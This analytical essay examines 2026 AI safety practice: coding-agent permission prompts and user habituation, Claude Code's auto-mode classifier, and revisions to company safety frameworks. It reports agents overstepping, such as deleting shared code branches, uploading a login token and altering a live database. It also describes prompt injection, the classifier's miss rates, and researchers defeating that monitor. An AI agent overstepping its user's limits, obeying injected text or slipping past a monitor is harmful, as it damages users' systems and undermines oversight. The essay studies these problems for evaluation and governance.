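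The choice of baseline matters even for a single release. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers had found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading US models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

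Moonshot therefore released a model that was less capable at hacking than it could have been, but that still scored about two and a half times as high as its predecessor. Removing the material probably had a limited effect because much of a model's hacking skill comes from being good at programming in general, which is how Anthropic explained the abilities of Mythos Preview. Moonshot could have withheld the weights and still sold access to the model. It did not necessarily lose that business by publishing them, since Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that it can keep selling access and subscriptions even when others run its models.

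Anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. That is probably harder than undoing a refusal, because a model that refuses still has the skill. If someone succeeds, Moonshot can't suspend the model as Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and the next developer can count it among the tools attackers already have.

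## Coding agents and permission prompts

Once a model is on sale, the person using it often decides what it may do. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands on a computer. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it will search the code, change several files, run the tests and keep trying until they pass. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers used AI agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

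A coding agent can do damage without anyone acting on its advice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists mistakes that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, made in internal use. It deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user wanted.

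An attacker can also make an agent act against its user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The agent receives both this content and the user's request as text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if the user had written them.

Coding agents therefore ask permission. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A permission prompt shows the proposed action and lets the user allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Asking every time is a strict rule, but it protects only users who read the prompts.

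### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws on records of how people used the company's products. Among people who had joined Claude Code since September 2025, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

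Anthropic concluded that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code also became more capable between August and December 2025, when its success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

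The figures for outside users compare different people as well as different levels of experience. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between September and February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

Interrupting an agent also guards against different problems than permission prompts are meant to catch. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, the most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they interrupted because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well if the agent is writing the wrong code, but it may come too late if the agent has just deleted something.

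Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with other precautions. Those developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could reach. There was also no clear link between checking the finished code and checking the agent's actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Code review may miss a harmful action, such as copying a password to the wrong place, if it leaves no trace in the code.

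The survey relied on developers' self-reports and did not compare autonomy with how often they interrupted the agent. Anthropic may therefore be right that experienced users supervise differently, but the change does not seem to replace the protection they gave up.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

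Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking without reading, and pointed out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented to them. Neither figure establishes whether users read the prompts. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve 97%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The comparison does show that users still pay attention to the agent in general. Testing whether they read the prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

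### Showing people something they should refuse

Anthropic paid a research company to run a study with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for it. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

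The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. But habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because more than four-fifths of testers approved the command even early on.

The testers may already have had this habit. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether people who get used to routine notifications also ignore similar-looking security warnings they have never seen before. The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and any damage would have been confined to a test environment. A developer working on a company's live systems might be more careful.

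*Tuning Out Security Warnings* gives a cleaner measure of habituation. In a three-week experiment, Vance and colleagues had 102 students install phone apps from a store built for the study. The students had to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and they passed a quiz on the list before starting. Among students who always saw the same style of warning, the refusal rate for the risky apps fell from 87% to 55%. It fell only to 76% among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

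About 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students had no reason to conclude that warnings were nearly always false alarms. They also still knew which permissions were dangerous, and at the end rated their concern at 6.03 out of 7 on average for the risky ones and 1.97 for the safe ones. They followed the rule less often even though they still held these beliefs, which is what one would expect from habituation. Some may still have decided that this store was harmless, since nothing bad happened when they broke the rule.

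The students began at 87% and Anthropic's testers at 17%, probably because the students knew exactly what to look for and saw it almost every day. The testers had to notice one unannounced command among dozens of ordinary ones. Their task was closer to a 2013 online experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. Only 14% noticed immediately when its message changed.

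### When ignoring a prompt makes sense

People who ignore security advice may be making a sensible choice. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that the effort of following such advice often outweighs the harm it prevents. For example, all the warnings that browsers show for errors in a website's security certificate appeared to be false alarms, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2009) reprints in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*.

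Permission prompts involve a similar trade-off. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A developer would then spend nearly three hours reading prompts for each dangerous command. That would be well worth it if the command would have wiped a company's customer records, but not if it would have destroyed only an hour's work. So it would be reasonable to skim most prompts and slow down for commands that could do serious damage.

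Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

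Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were also somewhat more careful with sensitive actions. While 36% often let an agent use the internet or outside services without close review, 21% often let it read passwords or other sensitive files that way, which is still a lot for an action that could expose a company's secrets. Among developers who had heard of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more.

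Some prompts are hard to judge even for someone who tries. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) found that most products show the user a raw command on a single line, with little indication of what it will do. A short command can run a long script that the prompt does not display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that gave too little information. These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people don't usually report an agent that works properly.

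The evidence fits a mixture of explanations. Developers have good reason to stop reading every prompt, and many supervise in other ways. But if they were only trying to save attention, far more than 13.6% of Anthropic's testers should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command. Yan (2026) found something similar in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study independent of Anthropic in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's instructions.

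### Rehberger's argument

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks the companies selling agents have grown careless too. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, he applies Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster to the whole industry.

Rehberger starts from the security engineering rule that a system should not trust input an attacker may have influenced. Language models don't follow instructions consistently, and outsiders can steer them through prompt injection, so he argues that developers should treat all model output as untrusted and put independent controls between it and anything important. Companies instead let models take consequential actions, while warning customers in the small print that AI can make mistakes. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax further "because it worked last time", as Rehberger paraphrases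 their reasoning, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Competition and the wish to save money speed this up. He notes that agents had already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database in everyday use.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, endorsed the essay. He had been wondering whether anyone would take prompt injection seriously before it caused a spectacular loss.

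Rehberger is right that a period without a successful attack proves little. Attackers choose when to strike, so the past rate of attacks may be no guide to next month's, and the rule of three does not apply. His comparison with the Shuttle is weaker, because NASA's managers departed step by step from a written standard, whereas many AI companies never adopted the rule he has in mind and may have ignored it from the start. He also mentions rivalry and cost, which could explain the companies' choices even if nobody had got used to the risk.

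Claude Code is a better test of his argument than the industry as a whole, because it did start with a strict rule. Its users drifted from that rule by clicking through the prompts or switching them off, and Anthropic then changed the rule.

### An automated check becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. A later version started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, the company announced it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

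In auto mode, Claude Code takes some actions without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project. A separate AI model, the classifier, reviews the rest and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

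Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so those that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

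This is much stronger evidence than most of the organisations in the earlier cases had when they relaxed a rule, and Anthropic collected it before changing the default. But the company also chose the comparison for auto mode. In March it had reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. By August it was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

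The standard had therefore moved from careful review to the review people actually did once they were used to the prompts. NASA's standard for the O-rings had moved in a similar way, but NASA could have grounded the Shuttle until it fixed the joint, whereas Anthropic could not make its customers read the prompts. Keeping a prompt that most people approve regardless would have preserved the rule without much of the protection. The change probably reduced the risk for most users, but it loosens the standard for the careful minority unless they switch back. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

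Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It reported that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submitted about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes it practical to leave its newer models running for hours. Its announcement gives no maximum miss rate for launch, so outsiders can't tell how bad the result would have had to be to delay it.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

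### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, reported much worse results in April 2026. Its 128 tasks made clear what the user wanted but left the limits vague, for example by not specifying exactly what the agent should delete. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because more than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which the classifier did not review. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

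The evaluation used deliberately difficult tasks, and it describes its result as compatible with Anthropic's 17%. It also tested the spring version, which Anthropic later improved. During a two-week pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier with simulated misbehaviour, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Still, the April result suggests that auto mode is much better at recognising an obviously dangerous command than at judging how much a vague request permits. People may be bad at that too, but we can't tell whether they are safer than auto mode without their results on the same tasks.

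Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would exclude success rates above about 0.4%. But ten tries at one scenario are not really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Much of the protection came from the models themselves, since on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them even with permission checks switched off. That low rate weakens Rehberger's premise that models are too unreliable to trust, at least for attacks like those in the test.

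Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted that coding agents would have their own *Challenger* disaster in 2026, and hoped he was wrong. Later in August, Rehberger reported that he could defeat auto mode's check in most of his attempts. Willison agreed with him that people should isolate agents from valuable data and systems if anyone might attack the agents.

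Auto mode reduces habituation by removing the repeated prompts that people had got used to, but it also requires them to trust another machine. Parasuraman's experiments with flight simulators suggest that people who have other work to do will watch a reliable automated check less and less. Longer unsupervised runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before more got through than under manual approval. The margin could be much smaller with vaguer requests.

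Inattentive people miss different things at different times, but everyone who uses auto mode relies on much the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a weakness in it can try the same attack on all of them. Users will have trouble noticing such a weakness from their own experience, because they can see what the classifier blocks but get no message when it wrongly lets an action through. At Gusto, a payroll software company, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, and the company's engineers could see each block. They would find out about a wrongly allowed action only if the damage showed.

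## Company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for the most severe risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic has had written thresholds for these risks since September 2023, and its main rivals soon adopted their own. However, Anthropic never published a maximum miss rate for auto mode to meet before it became the default. The company keeps old versions of its framework online, so outsiders can follow each change in the wording, as investigators did with NASA's rule on O-ring erosion by reading its flight reviews.

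### The if-then design

Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to catastrophic risks. These were harms directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody knew when models would become that dangerous, so the company made conditional promises. If tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before training the model further or releasing it.

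Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal them and governments could steal them only at significant expense. It also could not release the model until expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

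The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them at a sixth of the dangerous level. Since effective compute could grow only fourfold between tests, a model should fail one before it became dangerous. If it did, training would pause until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

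### Four clauses, version by version

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Same principle, but temporary measures can fill the gap | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals | As in 3.0, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
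| Rivals | Their models are no excuse; exception for an extreme emergency | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | The strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | As in 3.0 |
| Automated research | Only an early guess about ASL-4 | Doing an entry-level researcher's whole job, or dramatically speeding up progress | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of progress |
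| Security against governments | Theft possible only at significant expense | From March 2025, ASL-4 security if AI dramatically speeds up progress | Recommended for the industry | As in 3.0 |

The pause commitment weakened in two steps. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, it could now use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. It would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if the substitutes failed, which it expected to be rare.

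Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model for safety only if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. These additions restored little of the original promise, since any company is free to pause.

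Anthropic's position on competitors changed even more. In a footnote to version 1.0, it wrote that it could not justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' equally dangerous models, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". This ruled out the marginal risk argument it later used to defend Fable 5. Anthropic allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments first.

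A footnote in version 2.0 widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if any other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge that total risk and to press the US government for regulation. Version 3.0 made rivals' behaviour central to the policy. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them.

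The threshold for automated research matters because AI that can do AI research could speed up every other risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) divided this threshold into two levels. If a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have to describe the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and show that it had reduced them to an acceptable level. If AI dramatically accelerated AI progress, the model's weights would also need protection from theft by governments.

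On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, according to its online change log (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. Anthropic therefore dropped a limit just as its models were approaching it, as one would expect from a company avoiding a burdensome requirement. However, it had already started writing reports on the sabotage risk from its newest models, and version 3.0 made sabotage a separate risk category. Much of the analysis therefore continued, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable before going ahead.

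Anthropic then rewrote the remaining threshold twice. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3), and two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Under version 3.4, progress must reach double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly be the cause. This part of the threshold is not met if AI does most of the research but progress stays at its old pace because other sources of improvement have run out. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than speed up. The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher.

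Anthropic also narrowed its security requirements. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only certain insiders working for governments. Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak than by having an employee steal it. The argument may be right, but Anthropic cited no new measurements and made the change eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model. In version 3.0 of its framework, protection against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

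Some changes made the policy stricter. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered only catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. By version 3.4, it also covered catastrophes comparable to COVID-19. But to meet the threshold, a model now had to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas in version 3.0 it only had to give significant help to a team that already had experts.

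### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks that remain. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on safety, must approve the report if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a high risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

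The other main addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic intends to pursue but does not bind itself to meet. One goal was an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

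An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose when it had removed material from a report. It also stopped sharing the complete version with all staff who had regular clearance, saying some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. At least 200 employees must still receive it. The change leaves fewer people able to notice a problem and object, which was one of the weaknesses Vaughan found at NASA.

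### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said it introduced version 3.0 partly because risk was hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade governments or other companies to act.

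Anthropic wrote that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements on its own. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, and changed the rule because it expected that it would.

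Uncertainty about test results had previously made Anthropic stricter, so it does not by itself explain the change. Under version 2.0, if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It has kept and improved them since, and version 3.0 still requires them whatever other companies do. Anthropic responded to similar uncertainty by adding safeguards in 2025 and by dropping promises in 2026. By its own account, the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, while the higher levels might be impossible to achieve alone. The expected burden of compliance seems to explain the difference more than any change in the evidence does.

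### A mixed assessment from GovAI

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, write in a personal capacity that they disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They were most concerned about the loss of the pause commitment. Anthropic would have damaged its reputation by breaking that commitment, and a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to a high risk but defends a release is unlikely to have the same effect.

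Williams and Freund still preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the exception for rivals had always made its promise to pause conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Without that disincentive, its reports might be more candid. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

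Critics of Anthropic's new policy argue that the company could have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models. They say that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also fear that other companies will use the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

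### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. The second version, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and added AI that improves itself. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

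Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels, but wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. A general loss of concern cannot explain both decisions, since the two companies moved in opposite directions on closely related risks.

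Meta released its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the danger. Once another company releases a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe, so the threshold can loosen without any change to the policy.

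Between October 2024 and April 2025, all four companies adopted frameworks that made some allowance for what other developers did. Each company can present its version as a reasonable precaution, but together the frameworks create a risk that one developer's carelessness will allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

### The AI Safety Index and the November delay

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades AI companies on safety. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek received failing grades. The reviewers also criticised companies that had once banned military uses of their models and now sought defence contracts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited the index as evidence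 that companies were relaxing their safety standards as their models became more powerful.

The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, compared the latest findings to fire alarms. This advocacy does not make the index wrong, and anyone can check the changes to the written policies, but the grades also depend on what the institute and its reviewers think a responsible company should do. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add safety controls to suit their needs.

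Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by late November 2026 Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Earlier that year, Williams and Freund wrote that version 3.0 had led some people to lose trust in the company's commitments. These critics complained that Anthropic had made the pause commitment look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agreed that the company failed to correct that impression.

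On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks. The company wanted to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the measure as a pause in general release, which is narrower than the pause in training that the 2023 policy could require.

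The delay counts against the idea that Anthropic's standards have simply been eroding, because version 3.0 did not require the company to wait. But the criticism may have contributed to the decision, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A six-week delay may also cost much less than the open-ended pause the company had once promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

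### Testing for normalization

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions behind the *Challenger* disaster are present at AI companies. Commercial and national rivalry makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each model released without disaster makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next one. Safety teams may find problems that never reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own frameworks, much as Boeing did part of the government's certification of the 737 MAX. Staff at such a company could follow every procedure and still drift towards a disaster.

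Barkett and colleagues concede that this does not prove normalization is happening. A company that is learning will also revise its policies, and safety researchers can resign for many reasons. They therefore propose comparing the dates and content of the revisions with outside events. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If normalization is happening, changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and allowances for rivals should become more entrenched. They did not run this test, but the published versions are enough for a rough attempt.

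| Date | Revision | Likely trigger | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0: less frequent tests, new research threshold | A year of running the tests | Mostly learning |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0: wider exception for rivals | Concern about what rivals might do | Competition |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's second version and Meta's first | A deadline set at an international summit | Competition for the allowances; unclear for the rest |
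| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1: more detailed thresholds | Preparation for stronger models | Learning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version: allowance for rivals, persuasion dropped | Concern about less careful developers | Competition for the allowance; unclear for persuasion |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2: less protection against insiders | A launch eight days later | Probably the deadline |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 | Tests that could not rule out danger | Learning |
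| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's third version: manipulation added | Research on manipulation | Learning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0: pause commitment dropped | Rivals, politics and the cost of compliance | Competition |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4: clarifications and changes in both directions | Questions from readers and problems with definitions | Mostly learning |

The date of a policy revision is weak evidence of why a company made it, because competitive events are so common in AI. If rivals launched major models at regular monthly intervals, every revision would fall within about 15 days of a launch. Google DeepMind and Meta published their frameworks two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, but companies had already promised in May 2024 to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day that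 Hegseth met Amodei to demand fewer restrictions on military use. Anthropic had set at least one of the goals in its new Roadmap by 19 February, so it did not write the policy in response to that meeting, although the wider dispute had been going on since the autumn. A company's stated reasons, and whether it tightens or loosens a rule, are more informative than the date.

A deeper problem is that the test treats any response to competition as a sign of normalization. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA came to believe sincerely that damaged O-rings were safe enough to fly. A company that still sees the danger but relaxes its rules because a rival might overtake it has not normalized the risk in this sense.

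The record of Anthropic's biggest change points to rivalry rather than familiarity as the cause. Version 3.0 of its framework kept many of the old safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, but the company said it could not promise to follow them alone. It also prepared for the possibility that it would have to describe a risk as high and go ahead anyway. This is still drift in the sense used for the Shuttle, because nobody had shown that the risk was lower. But a company that had got used to the danger would be more likely to call the old safeguards excessive, and Anthropic did not argue that years of safe releases had shown them to be unnecessary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make explicit allowances for rival developers, and these do not depend on a good safety record.

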